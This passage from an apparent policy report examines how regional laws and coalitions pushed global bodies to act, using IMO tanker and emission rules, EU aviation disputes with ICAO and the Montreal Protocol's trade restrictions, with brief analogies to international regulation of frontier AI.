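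States also seek further limits once they have an area. Mediterranean governments obtained only a sulphur limit at first. REMPEC's *Proposal to designate the Mediterranean Sea, as a whole* would add the nitrogen limits. REMPEC, the region's marine pollution centre, prepared the draft for 22 states and the European Commission to submit.

### Particularly Sensitive Sea Areas

Coastal states can also ask the IMO to designate a Particularly Sensitive Sea Area, an area of ecological, economic or scientific value that shipping could damage. The committee does this by resolution, under guidelines, without amending a treaty. Ships' duties come only from the protective measures that accompany designation, such as shipping lanes, zones to avoid or mandatory reports. Each measure needs its own legal basis in an IMO treaty or other instrument, so a coalition has to win agreement on both the area and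 each measure.

In 2003 Belgium, France, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom proposed such an area for their western waters. The tanker *Prestige* had broken up and sunk off Spain in November 2002, and its heavy fuel oil had fouled long stretches of coast. The six governments wanted to bar single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from the entire area. Other states objected that this would interfere with freedom of navigation, and the sponsors dropped the ban. The committee designated the area in October 2004, and the new protective measure required tankers carrying heavy oil to report to the coastal authorities. The Europeans pursued the ban separately, through the global rules on tankers.

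All the Baltic coastal states except Russia asked for the sea to become a Particularly Sensitive Sea Area. Russia opposed them, and in 2005 the committee designated the Baltic without Russian waters. The other eight states still got much of what they wanted, because tankers loading at Russian ports had to cross the protected area to reach the ocean, but they could not extend the status to Russia's coast over its government's objection.

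States are still proposing these areas. The 2025 meeting that approved the North-East Atlantic area also received a proposal covering two marine reserves, Nasca Ridge and Grau Tropical Sea, according to ABS's *MEPC 83 Brief*. Such areas may also help with a problem created by the sulphur limits, which many ships meet by washing their exhaust and discharging the dirty water into the sea. In 2026 the committee agreed that states proposing a sensitive area should assess whether it needs measures against this discharge, as LISCR's *IMO MEPC 84 Meeting Summary* (2026) reports for the Liberian ship registry.

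### Why the other states agree

A government far from Europe gives up little by accepting an emission control area in European waters. Its own coastal traffic is unaffected, and its ships face extra costs only when they enter the area. Many of these ships already carry low-sulphur fuel, because they cannot reach Rotterdam or Hamburg without crossing the North Sea area.

The proposing states also bear a good part of the cost. Shipowners buy the fuel, but they will probably pass some of the expense on in freight rates, and much of the cargo in these waters is going to or from European ports. No published estimate divides the cost by country, so the size of the proposing states' share is a guess. Their share is surely smaller for ships that only pass through. This may be part of the reason for Russia's reservation, since much of its seaborne trade leaves the Baltic and has to go around western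 Europe.

The treaty already contained the criteria and limits before anyone proposed the North-East Atlantic area, so a state can accept the area without accepting that Europeans may invent new kinds of restriction. The tanker ban proposed in 2003 was also regional and also came from states with a strong grievance, but it would have kept a class of ships out of a vast stretch of sea, and no existing category of rule provided for that. Two proposals are too few to prove that the existing category made the difference. Other states may have been warier than usual of the tanker ban because of the shock of the *Prestige* and the speed with which the six governments acted.

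Reciprocity may matter too. The United States and Canada have areas of their own, so it would be awkward for either to object in principle to another state's. Any coastal state that might want an area later also has some reason to avoid setting a precedent for refusal. These explanations are inferences from the rules and outcomes, because delegations that stay silent don't have to give reasons. Weak proposals may also never reach the committee, which would make its record of agreement look better than it is.

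### What happens outside the boundary

A ship can go back to 0.50% sulphur fuel as soon as it leaves an emission control area. Ships can also switch modes on engines certified for both the ordinary and the stricter nitrogen limits, and the crew must log whether the cleaner mode is on when the ship enters or leaves an area. The North-East Atlantic area extends at most 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the proposing states left out the waters around the Azores, Madeira and the Canary Islands.

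A limit that applies only in one region's waters is tolerable for sulphur, because the people most exposed live near the ships that emit it. Such a limit would do little about carbon dioxide, which warms the climate equally wherever a ship releases it. Frontier AI looks more like carbon dioxide, since a company can train a model in one country and people can use or misuse it in almost any other. Coastal states that wanted to change how ships behave everywhere had to get the worldwide rule changed, and other governments had much more to lose from that than from a regional limit.

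## Case histories of regional laws that moved the global body: tankers and aircraft

In August 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, the US Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act, which aimed to change how oil tankers were built worldwide without waiting for a worldwide rule. Section 4115, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), required tankers in US waters, including foreign ships, to have a double hull, meaning two layers of steel with a space between them, so that damage to the outer layer need not release the oil. Tankers already in service had to comply by a date that depended on their age and size, but with a few exceptions no single-hull tanker could operate in US waters after 1 January 2010.

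The IMO committee adopted its own double-hull rules in March 1992, as amendments to MARPOL. They applied to tankers ordered from July 1993, and older ships had to convert or retire when they were 25 or 30 years old. The rules for existing ships took effect gradually from 1995 because, according to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, shipyards could not have converted every tanker at once.

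The United States had prompted these amendments but reserved its position on them. Its delegation supported the principle, according to Marine Link's *Double Hull Update*, a May 1992 account by Coast Guard staff. But the IMO also allowed a "mid-deck" tanker, which has a horizontal deck through its cargo tanks instead of a double bottom. No such ship was in operation or under construction, and US law permitted no alternative to the double hull. The global rule was stricter than US law in places, and would have applied to about 40 American tankers sooner.

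The American law kept old tankers out of American waters but did not force them into retirement. *Conclusions and Recommendations*, from the National Academies' 1998 study, forecast that some of the excluded ships would keep trading elsewhere until MARPOL retired them, possibly as late as 2023. European governments therefore had reason to worry about where those ships would go.

### The *Erika*: the IMO acts before the EU does

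In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 26-year-old single-hull tanker, spilled heavy fuel oil off Brittany. The European Commission proposed a faster phase-out for European ports in March 2000. It divided single-hull tankers into three categories, which the later rules also used:

- Category 1: large tankers, mostly built before 1982, without ballast tanks placed to protect the cargo
- Category 2: large tankers with such ballast tanks, mostly built between 1982 and 1996
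- Category 3: smaller tankers, from 5,000 tons deadweight (the weight a ship can carry)

The Commission wanted these ships phased out by 2005, 2010 and 2015 respectively. It took the 2010 date from the American law. Without a common rule, Europe risked receiving ships that the United States had turned away.

The IMO brought its decision forward to April 2001, Marine Link reported, and adopted final dates of 2007 for Category 1 and 2015 for the others. The EU did not pass its own law until February 2002, and that law, *Regulation (EC) No 417/2002* (2002), used the IMO's dates. The European Commission later complained in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) that lawmakers had "watered down considerably" its original plan.

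The Europeans did get a stricter rule for their own ports. The IMO's text let a flag state keep some newer single-hull ships trading after 2015, until they were 25 years old, but it also let port states refuse them entry. The EU used that right in its regulation, which closed every EU port to them.

### The *Prestige*: the EU legislates between two IMO meetings

The *Prestige* was also a 26-year-old Category 1 ship. Its sinking in November 2002 prompted the failed proposal for a tanker ban in western European waters. Under the new timetable it could have traded until March 2005. It had loaded in Russia and Latvia, which were not then in the EU, and was bound for Asia. A law that applied only to ships using EU ports would not have stopped it, which helps explain why European governments wanted a global rule even after deciding to pass their own law.

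| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2002 | The Commission proposes a faster phase-out and a ban on carrying heavy oil in single-hull tankers |
| 10 April 2003 | The IMO circulates a similar proposal from the 15 EU states and the Commission |
| 14–18 July 2003 | The IMO committee agrees on 2005 for Category 1 and leaves the other decisions to a special session |
| 22 July 2003 | The EU adopts its own regulation |
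| 21 October 2003 | The EU regulation enters into force |
| 4 December 2003 | The IMO committee adopts a faster global phase-out |
| 5 April 2005 | The global phase-out enters into force |

At the July meeting there was substantial support for retiring Category 2 and 3 ships by 2010, but some delegations objected that this would scrap tankers less than 20 years old. The EU passed its regulation four days after the meeting ended, before the special session and without the changes discussed there in July, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual's *Single Hull Tanker Phase Out* (2003).

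William O'Neil, the IMO's Secretary-General, objected to the EU acting alone. He argued that the IMO had responded to the *Erika* to everyone's satisfaction and had already agreed to fast-track the European proposals. Marine Link's *EU Regulation on Single-Hull Oil Tankers Sparks Concern* (2003) reports his disappointment and his view that shipping needs standards that apply everywhere.

In December the committee worked from the European proposal and a compromise text from Japan. Japan supported the faster phase-out in principle but warned that an immediate ban on heavy oil in single-hull ships would seriously disrupt some countries' trade. Delegations argued over whether individual tankers could continue past 2010, and until what age. They dropped the option of 20 years but could not choose between 23 and 25 on the first day, according to IMO's *Consideration and Adoption of Amendments to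 MARPOL 73/78*. A working group then met for two days, and the final text set the limit at 25 years.

The committee adopted the package by consensus, though the United States again reserved its position. Russia argued that until the amendments took effect in April 2005, no party could turn away a ship for reasons outside the existing MARPOL rules. This challenged the law the EU had been applying since October. But the committee also accepted the American view, supported by Singapore and Panama, that the new clause on port entry did not limit a state's right to set other conditions consistent with international law. The United States had good reason to protect that right, since its own double-hull law depended on it. IMO's *Decisions on Thursday, 4 December 2003* reports both the Russian and American statements.

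### How much the Europeans obtained

The final dates in the European Union's *Regulation 2003/1726* (2003) almost exactly match those in IMO's *Amendments to Regulation 13G, Addition of New Regulation 13H*, and the differences are in the exceptions.

| Ships | Commission proposal, 2000 | IMO 2001 and EU 2002 | EU, July 2003 | IMO, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 2005 | 2007 | 2005 | 2005 |
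| Category 2 | 2010 | 2015 | 2010 | 2010, or up to 2015 with the flag state's permission |
| Category 3 | 2015 | 2015 | 2010 | 2010, or up to 2015 with the flag state's permission |
| Single hulls of 5,000 tons or more carrying heavy oil | No ban | No ban | Banned from October 2003 | Banned from April 2005, with exceptions |

A flag state could give this permission only if the ship passed a structural inspection, and only until the ship was 25. (Both the EU and the IMO had looser terms for ships with a double bottom or double sides.)

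A Category 2 tanker with a plain single hull, delivered in 1988, could have traded until 2014 under the 2001 rules. Under the EU's 2003 law, it had to stop using European ports in 2010. The IMO's 2003 rules also set 2010 as the end date, but the ship's flag state could extend this to 2013. European ports could still refuse the ship during those three years because the IMO text expressly allowed it, so the coalition kept its 2010 date in its own ports. On other routes, the global rule shortened the ship's working life by one to four years.

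The heavy-oil ban ended up weaker. Some countries said it would endanger their crude oil trade, and the IMO let flag states exempt ships carrying the less dense heavy crudes, again subject to inspection and the 25-year limit. Port states could refuse these ships too. A December 2003 article was headlined *IMO saves face and EU claims victory*, which seems a fair description of both.

### How the EU acts without a seat

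In 2003 the EU had 15 member states and the IMO had about 160. Together the EU states had less than a tenth of the members' votes, and the IMO committee needs two-thirds to adopt an amendment. Their advantage was that they could make one proposal, hold to it, and credibly say what would happen in their ports if it failed.

Only states can be members of the IMO, so the EU's member states present its common position, often in a joint paper with the Commission, as they did in April 2003. Commission officials may attend and speak but not vote.

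EU law also limits what a member state can propose to the IMO on its own. In 2005 Greece sent the IMO a proposal on checking whether ships and ports complied with security rules. The EU had already written those rules into its own legislation, and the Commission took Greece to court. In *Commission v Greece* (C-45/07), decided in 2009, the EU's Court of Justice held that Greece had broken EU law, because the subject now fell within the EU's exclusive powers and the proposal could have started a process leading to new IMO rules that affected EU legislation. The ruling applied even though Greece was a member of the IMO and the EU was not. Greece also argued that the Commission had failed to cooperate by refusing to discuss the proposal beforehand. The court held that even such a failure would not entitle Greece to act alone.

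A regional law can therefore keep a coalition's members to a common position as well as put pressure on outsiders. By the court's reasoning, once the EU had set phase-out dates for tankers, a member with a large shipping industry could no longer propose later ones at the IMO. Most coalitions have no court that can hold their members to a position this way. A common position also makes negotiation less flexible, because delegates may have to consult 26 other governments before they can change it.

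The prospect of joining the EU probably helped as well. Cyprus and Malta had large ship registries and were due to become members in May 2004, after which they would have to apply the EU's rules anyway. Cyprus joined Canada and Denmark in asking the December 2003 session to encourage states to apply the new phase-out early. Without the prospect of membership, a registry state might have resisted.

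### Aircraft noise: a partial success under threat

The EU met much stronger resistance when it tried to restrict noisy aircraft. Airlines could make older jets comply with ICAO's noise limits by fitting hushkits, which muffle the engines. In April 1999 the EU adopted Regulation 925/1999, which barred airlines from adding hushkitted jets to European registers. From April 2002 it would also have kept out foreign hushkitted jets that were not already serving Europe. The regulation's test was based largely on engine design rather than measured noise, so a jet could meet ICAO's limits and still fail it.

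American companies made most of the hushkits and many of the aircraft. In March 1999, before the EU had adopted the regulation, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that threatened to ban Concorde, the supersonic jet that British and French airlines flew. The EU postponed its regulation by a year. In March 2000 the United States filed a complaint with the ICAO Council, which can decide disputes between states under article 84 of the Chicago Convention. The United States had to name the 15 member states because the EU is not a party to the convention. The Council rejected the member states' preliminary objections that November but never ruled on the substance.

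The dispute ended with ICAO adopting new global rules and Europe backing down. In June 2001 the ICAO Council adopted a stricter noise standard for new aircraft types, to apply from 2006. It lowered the old limits by a total of 10 decibels, summed across three measuring points. A few months later the ICAO Assembly endorsed a "balanced approach" to airport noise, under which authorities consider quieter aircraft, land-use planning and changes to flight procedures, and do not impose operating restrictions as a first resort.

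In March 2002 the EU repealed the hushkit regulation, two weeks after its own court had upheld it. The replacement, Directive 2002/30, let airports that had assessed the alternatives restrict aircraft that only narrowly met the old noise limit.

The Europeans got a stricter standard for future designs and a lawful way to restrict some old jets at particular airports, but not a global phase-out of hushkitted aircraft. It is unclear how much the regulation contributed to the new standard, because ICAO's environmental committee was already working on one, and many aircraft then in production could meet it, so manufacturers had little reason to fight it.

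### Aviation carbon: the EU retreats and tries again

In 2008 the EU decided to include aviation in its emissions trading system, in which companies must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From 2012 the law covered the entire distance of every flight to or from an EU airport. An airline flying from San Francisco to London would have needed allowances even for its emissions over California.

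American airlines challenged the law, and in December 2011 the EU's Court of Justice upheld it. The court reasoned that the Chicago Convention did not bind the EU itself, and that the EU could regulate aircraft that chose to use its airports. China still forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and India told its airlines not to cooperate. The US Congress passed a bill that let the transportation secretary prohibit American airlines from complying.

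On 12 November 2012 the Commission announced that it would suspend the law for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, a measure known as "stop the clock". It backed down before the American bill against compliance became law, which happened when President Obama signed it on 27 November. Similarly, the IMO had sped up its tanker phase-out in 2001 before the EU passed a law.

In October 2016, ICAO's Assembly adopted the global alternative, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). It requires airlines to offset their emissions above a baseline by paying for cuts elsewhere. Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* gives the baseline as 85% of the 2019 level. If an airline emitted 100 tonnes in 2019 and now emits 105, in line with the industry average, it must offset about 20 tonnes.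 Under the EU's system, it would have to surrender allowances for all 105, although it might receive some of them free. States could also choose whether to take part in CORSIA before 2027.

CORSIA gave the EU a reason to keep its own law suspended. Lawmakers have repeatedly extended the suspension, which now runs to 31 December 2026, according to GreenAir News. *EU ETS proposal*, an analysis by the SASHA Coalition, a campaign group, argues that the promise of CORSIA has served for over a decade as a justification for not fully regulating aviation emissions. On this view, the EU law pushed ICAO to act, but ICAO's scheme then became a reason not to apply that law in full.

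EU law required the Commission to assess CORSIA by 1 July 2026 and, if the result was negative, to propose extending the trading system to flights leaving Europe. One test was whether CORSIA covered at least 70% of international aviation emissions. Euronews (2026) reported that an industry group put the figure at about 60%.

The Commission found that CORSIA "has not been sufficiently strengthened yet" (quoted by S&P Global), and on 17 July 2026 it proposed a limited expansion of the EU's emissions trading system. The present scope would continue through 2028. From 2029 the system would also cover flights from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to airports within 5,000 km of the EU's geographical centre. Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS*. In 2032 the Commission would assess CORSIA again and could then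 shrink the system back to European flights or consider extending it to all departing flights.

The 5,000 km radius excludes the three governments that fought hardest in 2012. Measured from the EU's centre in southern Germany, it includes Dubai and Doha but no airport in the mainland United States, China or India. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, explained the expansion as a matter of fair competition between destinations inside the EU and those just outside it. That could explain why nearby countries are included, but fear of another confrontation explains the choice of radius at least as well.

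ICAO (2026) warned the same day that the expansion would undermine the only global measure on emissions from international flights. The airport association ACI EUROPE called for a stronger CORSIA instead of "an expanding patchwork of regional measures" in *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (2026). Some EU member states had already defended the existing division in a paper to the Council of the EU.

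The European Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal on these flights, and national governments would have until the end of 2028 to write it into their laws, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026). But the current suspension expires well before then, so Parliament and the member states have good reason to settle the rules for 2027 and 2028 quickly.

### The accident, the law or the industry

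The tanker rules closely followed accidents, but an accident and a request for action do not seem to have been enough to bring about a faster phase-out. The *Braer* was wrecked on Shetland in January 1993, and later that month European ministers called for action at the IMO on existing tankers, including upgrading them or phasing them out. In 1997 the *Nakhodka* broke up off Japan and spilled heavy fuel oil. The IMO still kept its 1992 timetable until 2001. After the *Erika* spill, the Commission proposed a regional law in little more than three months, and the IMO changed the timetable within 17 months. The comparison is rough because the spills differed in size and damage.

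The *Erika* and *Prestige* are a closer comparison. Both were 26-year-old Category 1 tankers carrying heavy fuel oil, and both sank off western Europe. The *Erika* sinking led to global phase-out dates of 2007 and 2015, and the *Prestige* sinking led to dates of 2005 and 2010. The EU had only proposed a law when the IMO committee made its 2001 decision, but had one in force when the committee decided again in December 2003. This fits the claim that regional legislation led to the stricter dates.

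However, the *Prestige* was the second such disaster in three years, so governments that had accepted a slow phase-out in 2001 now had to defend it. A faster phase-out had also become cheaper because more tankers already had double hulls. According to Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, the double-hulled share of the world fleet rose from 22% in 1997 to 51% at the end of 2002. Another 600 tankers were on order. Owners who had already paid for double hulls stood to gain if a global rule forced older single-hull tankers out of service.

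The July 2003 session also complicates the case that the EU law influenced the committee. The committee accepted the 2005 date for Category 1 before the EU adopted its regulation, and support for 2010 was already substantial. Delegates knew that a European law was coming, so it could have influenced them before it was adopted. That makes the claim hard to refute, because anything that happened while delegates were expecting the law can be credited to it. The best case for the law's importance is the narrower claim that it made the Europeans very unlikely to agree in December to a later date.

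Industry's wish for a single rule helps explain why it wanted global bodies to make the decisions, but not how strict those decisions were. After the December vote, Intertanko called the IMO "the appropriate body" for shipping legislation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *International Maritime Organization agrees to ban single-hull tankers by 2010* (2003). Airlines and airports have said much the same about ICAO's role in regulating carbon. A company facing a strict regional rule may push for an equally strict global rule so that its competitors have to pay too, or for a weak global rule to replace the regional one. Tanker owners with new ships had some reason to want the strict version. Airlines mostly wanted the EU's system not to apply outside Europe.

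The regional threat probably brought the tanker phase-out forward, and the accidents probably made the threat believable. But there is no way to test what would have happened in 2003 without the EU regulation. The official reports record what delegations proposed and objected to, but seldom why they gave way. EU officials also had an interest in claiming that pressure worked, and IMO officials had an interest in claiming that it was unnecessary.

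### Market size and retaliation

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that the EU often sets global rules without negotiating them. Companies want access to its large market, and if making a separate version for Europe is too difficult or expensive, they follow the European rule worldwide. They may then ask their own governments to adopt it, so that domestic competitors face the same costs. The effect also requires capable regulators who want strict rules, and customers who cannot easily move.

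This account fits the double-hull rule well for new ships. A shipowner cannot remove the second hull after leaving New York, so a tanker that meets the American rule meets it on every voyage. But owners could send new tankers to strict ports and keep using old ones elsewhere. Oil trade through EU ports made up only about 28% of the world's tanker trade, which left plenty of other work for old ships, so the Europeans needed the IMO to get rid of them altogether.

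The EU could charge airlines for emissions on routes that touched Europe, but market forces would not spread the charge to other routes, because an airline can surrender carbon allowances for its flights to Paris and change nothing about its flights to Tokyo. A rule on how a company trains an AI model might spread more like the double hull, since the same model can go to every market. A rule on which features a company releases could have no effect outside the region that adopts it.

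Bradford's conditions concern companies and markets, and give less weight to what a company's home government might do, which was decisive for aircraft. The hushkit and carbon laws imposed costs on American airlines and manufacturers, and Washington could threaten European ones in return. In the carbon dispute, China could also put Airbus orders at risk. Single-hull tankers, by contrast, were owned and flagged in many countries. The most powerful potential opponent, the United States, had passed a similar law in 1990, so it could hardly object in principle to a port state setting its own conditions for tankers.

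The EU's market was large in all three disputes, so market size alone cannot explain why the tanker dispute ended differently. A better predictor may be whether the companies that bear the cost have a government able and willing to defend them. Leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a regional law on frontier AI, such as the EU's AI Act, looks more exposed to retaliation than the tanker rules were. But the EU retreated only partly in the two aircraft disputes. Airports kept some power to restrict noisy jets, and airlines still pay for their emissions on flights within Europe.

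## Case history of the ozone treaty and its trade restrictions

The European laws on tankers and aircraft pressured outsiders through one region's ports and airports. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states used the treaty itself to apply pressure, agreeing not to trade in the regulated chemicals with any state that stayed out. The treaty now has 198 parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat at the United Nations Environment Programme.

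The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Like carbon dioxide, CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released.

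### The Toronto Group against the European Community

The United States banned CFCs in non-essential spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar measures. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a similar worldwide ban. This coalition, which became known as the Toronto Group, argued that the American ban had shown this was feasible and affordable (*Ozone Diplomacy*, 2019). The European Community, the EU's predecessor, wanted to limit CFC production capacity instead.

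By early 1985 the Toronto Group was offering a choice of four measures. Three would have cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 70% or more, and the fourth would have cut all uses by 20%. The Community proposed cutting the use of CFCs in sprays by 30% and capping production capacity at its existing level.

In its *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), the Commission of the European Communities called the Toronto Group's plan "a multi-option to disaster". Uses of CFCs other than in sprays had grown by 4.5% a year between 1976 and 1983. The Commission calculated that if they kept growing by even 3% a year, production would triple by 2030 even with no increase in spray use. This was a good argument against a rule limited to sprays. But European factories were running at about 65% of capacity, so the Community's own cap would have let their output grow by about half before limiting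 it.

Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home, which would have left most of the new costs to the other. The two sides had not settled the dispute by March 1985, when states concluded the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Two months later British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The US Congress also threatened unilateral cuts and trade bans, according to *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. This agreement went well beyond what either side had proposed in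 1985. The Community went further in March 1989, when its ministers agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*.

### How many states had to join first

Negotiators also had to decide when the treaty would take effect. Under the draft of early September 1987, countries with 40% of world CFC production could together have blocked it by not ratifying. The United States then proposed letting any country with at least 10% block it alone, so the Americans, the Europeans, Japan and the Soviet Union would all have had to ratify. American officials said they wanted to protect their companies from competitors in countries that had not accepted the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. The Soviet Union supported the proposal, but Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several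 Scandinavian countries opposed it. New Zealand's chief delegate compared it to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch".

The final minimum participation threshold was lower. Under *Article 16* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had joined and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption.

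The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists 1986 consumption for 20 countries and regions. The United States and the European Community together accounted for about 62% of the listed total, and for less of the true world total, so they needed another large consumer, such as Japan or the Soviet Union, to reach the two-thirds threshold. Neither the United States nor the Community had the one-third share that would have let it block the treaty alone. The threshold gave companies some assurance that their main competitors would face the same limits. The treaty took effect on time.

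### What article 4 bars

The non-party trade restrictions are in article 4. The original version, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reproduces as *Article 4*, introduced them in stages:

1. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, every party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties.
2. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties.
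3. Within three years, the parties had to list products that contained the chemicals. Each party that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties.
4. Within five years, the parties had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and stop offering new subsidies or credits for equipment that would help those countries produce the chemicals.

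Industrial countries could at first keep exporting CFCs to non-parties, but the accounting rules discouraged it. The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes of CFCs and exported 30 to a non-party, its consumption would count as 100 tonnes instead of 70, and it would have to make larger cuts elsewhere. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. Later amendments banned these exports.

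The product list took effect in May 1992. It covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, spray cans, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels, and prepolymers, which are ingredients for plastics and foams. A country that stayed out of the treaty and made refrigerators with CFCs would lose its export markets in the treaty countries within a year.

The parties never restricted products made with CFCs but not containing them, a very wide range of goods that included electronics and flash-frozen food. They dropped the idea after the treaty's expert panel found in 1993 that testing for residues would be very expensive for some of these products and would detect nothing in others, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

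A state that had not joined the treaty could avoid the import bans if it submitted data showing that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and a meeting of the parties found that it did. This exemption also made the restrictions easier to defend legally. World trade rules generally forbid import bans and discrimination between countries, but allow exceptions to protect health or conserve exhaustible resources. The OECD points out that, because of the exemption, the treaty did not discriminate on the basis of membership as such. No country had brought a trade dispute over the restrictions by 1997, so no tribunal had tested this argument.

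### Why reluctant states joined

South Korea had good reason to stay outside the treaty, because it could probably have become self-sufficient in ozone-depleting chemicals. Its factories supplied 36% of what it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were the United States and Europe. It acceded on 27 February 1992, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, three months before the product list took effect.

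The timing suggests that the trade threat mattered, and the OECD calls Korea perhaps the most important example of its effect. But the OECD infers Korea's motive from the country's circumstances and cites no statement by the Korean government. Electronics makers mostly used CFCs for cleaning, so the restriction that the parties abandoned in 1993 would have covered many of their products. If fear for these exports persuaded Korea, the threat worked even though the parties could not have carried it out.

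India and China had less to fear from a trade ban because their domestic markets were large enough to support their own CFC industries. They used few CFCs in 1986, but together they had nearly 40% of the world's people, many of whom would soon be able to afford refrigerators. The treaty already gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person ten extra years to comply. India and China said this was not enough and that they would join only with adequate financial help.

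In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on its executive committee, and a measure needs the votes of two-thirds of each group to pass. The parties set aside $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover the accession of China, which joined in 1991, and India, which joined in 1992. They added $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99, bringing the total to almost $1.3 billion.

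### Threat and payment

Very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the 1990 agreement on the Fund, and many joined soon after it. The trade restrictions and the grace period had been in the treaty since 1987, so the money looks decisive. A report from the time by the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that many developing countries were waiting for concrete assistance before joining. However, the first import ban took effect in 1990 and the product ban was approaching, so the trade restrictions may also have influenced their decisions.

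Studies of the treaty have not cleanly separated the effects of the trade restrictions from those of financial assistance. Brack (1996), in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, concluded that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting signatories. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, examined why Thailand, India and South Korea ratified and found that trade restrictions and assistance complemented each other. The OECD considered it impossible to measure their relative importance. It suggested that the Fund first brought in India and China, which greatly reduced the market outside the treaty, and that the trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for almost every other country.

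This sequence is plausible because it explains why different countries responded to different incentives. The threat of trade restrictions explains Korea's case better than the payment does, since Korea expected its costs to far exceed what the Fund would pay and later agreed, when asked, not to draw on the Fund at all. India and China had more bargaining power and got money. A state with a large domestic AI market and its own leading developers would probably be more like India and China than Korea.

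Substitutes also made joining cheaper over time. Industries insisted in 1987 that no economical alternatives existed, but Texas Instruments, for example, changed its production process so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year. *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* reports that the phase-out was faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected. In *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Dialogue Earth argues that advances in substitutes began long before the treaty and helped make it possible. But the treaty also encouraged companies to develop substitutes, by making it clear that CFCs had a limited future. A government that joined in 1992 was probably responding to some combination of the threat, the money and the fall in costs.

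The incentives had side effects. Some countries rapidly acquired capacity to produce the chemicals to qualify for more compensation. The long grace period also kept old technology in use. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese manufacturers that had switched to CFC-free models exported more. Developing countries could still legally make CFCs after industrial countries had stopped, so smugglers could disguise new chemicals as legal shipments. The OECD estimated this illegal trade at about 20,000 tonnes a year.

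### Tightening the limits, and the Kigali Amendment

The 50% cut in CFCs that governments agreed in 1987 would have done too little to protect the ozone layer. The parties later tightened the rules through adjustments, which bind every party without ratification. They required industrial countries to end CFC production by the end of 1995, with a few exemptions for essential uses, and turned the freeze on halons into a phase-out by the end of 1993. In 1997 they moved the end date for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 2010 to 2005 in those countries. Although the treaty allows a vote, the parties made these decisions by consensus.

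Amendments to add chemicals applied to far fewer states than tighter limits on the original CFCs did, because each state had to ratify an amendment to be bound by it. In 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, and a tighter limit on the original CFCs applied to all of them, but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 amendment.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are potent greenhouse gases. Because HFCs were not on the treaty's list, the parties could not limit them by adjustment, however large the majority. By 7 November 2025, 169 parties had ratified the amendment (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/17*, 2025). Madagascar became the 174th on 10 August 2026 (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change*, 2026).

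The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's current text of *Article 4* extends the trade bans to HFCs, but the Kigali Amendment delays these bans until 2033. A state that belongs to the treaty still counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. Most of the 174 states that joined the amendment therefore did so long before they would have lost any trade by waiting, though they could anticipate the bans.

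### How scientists found illegal CFC-11

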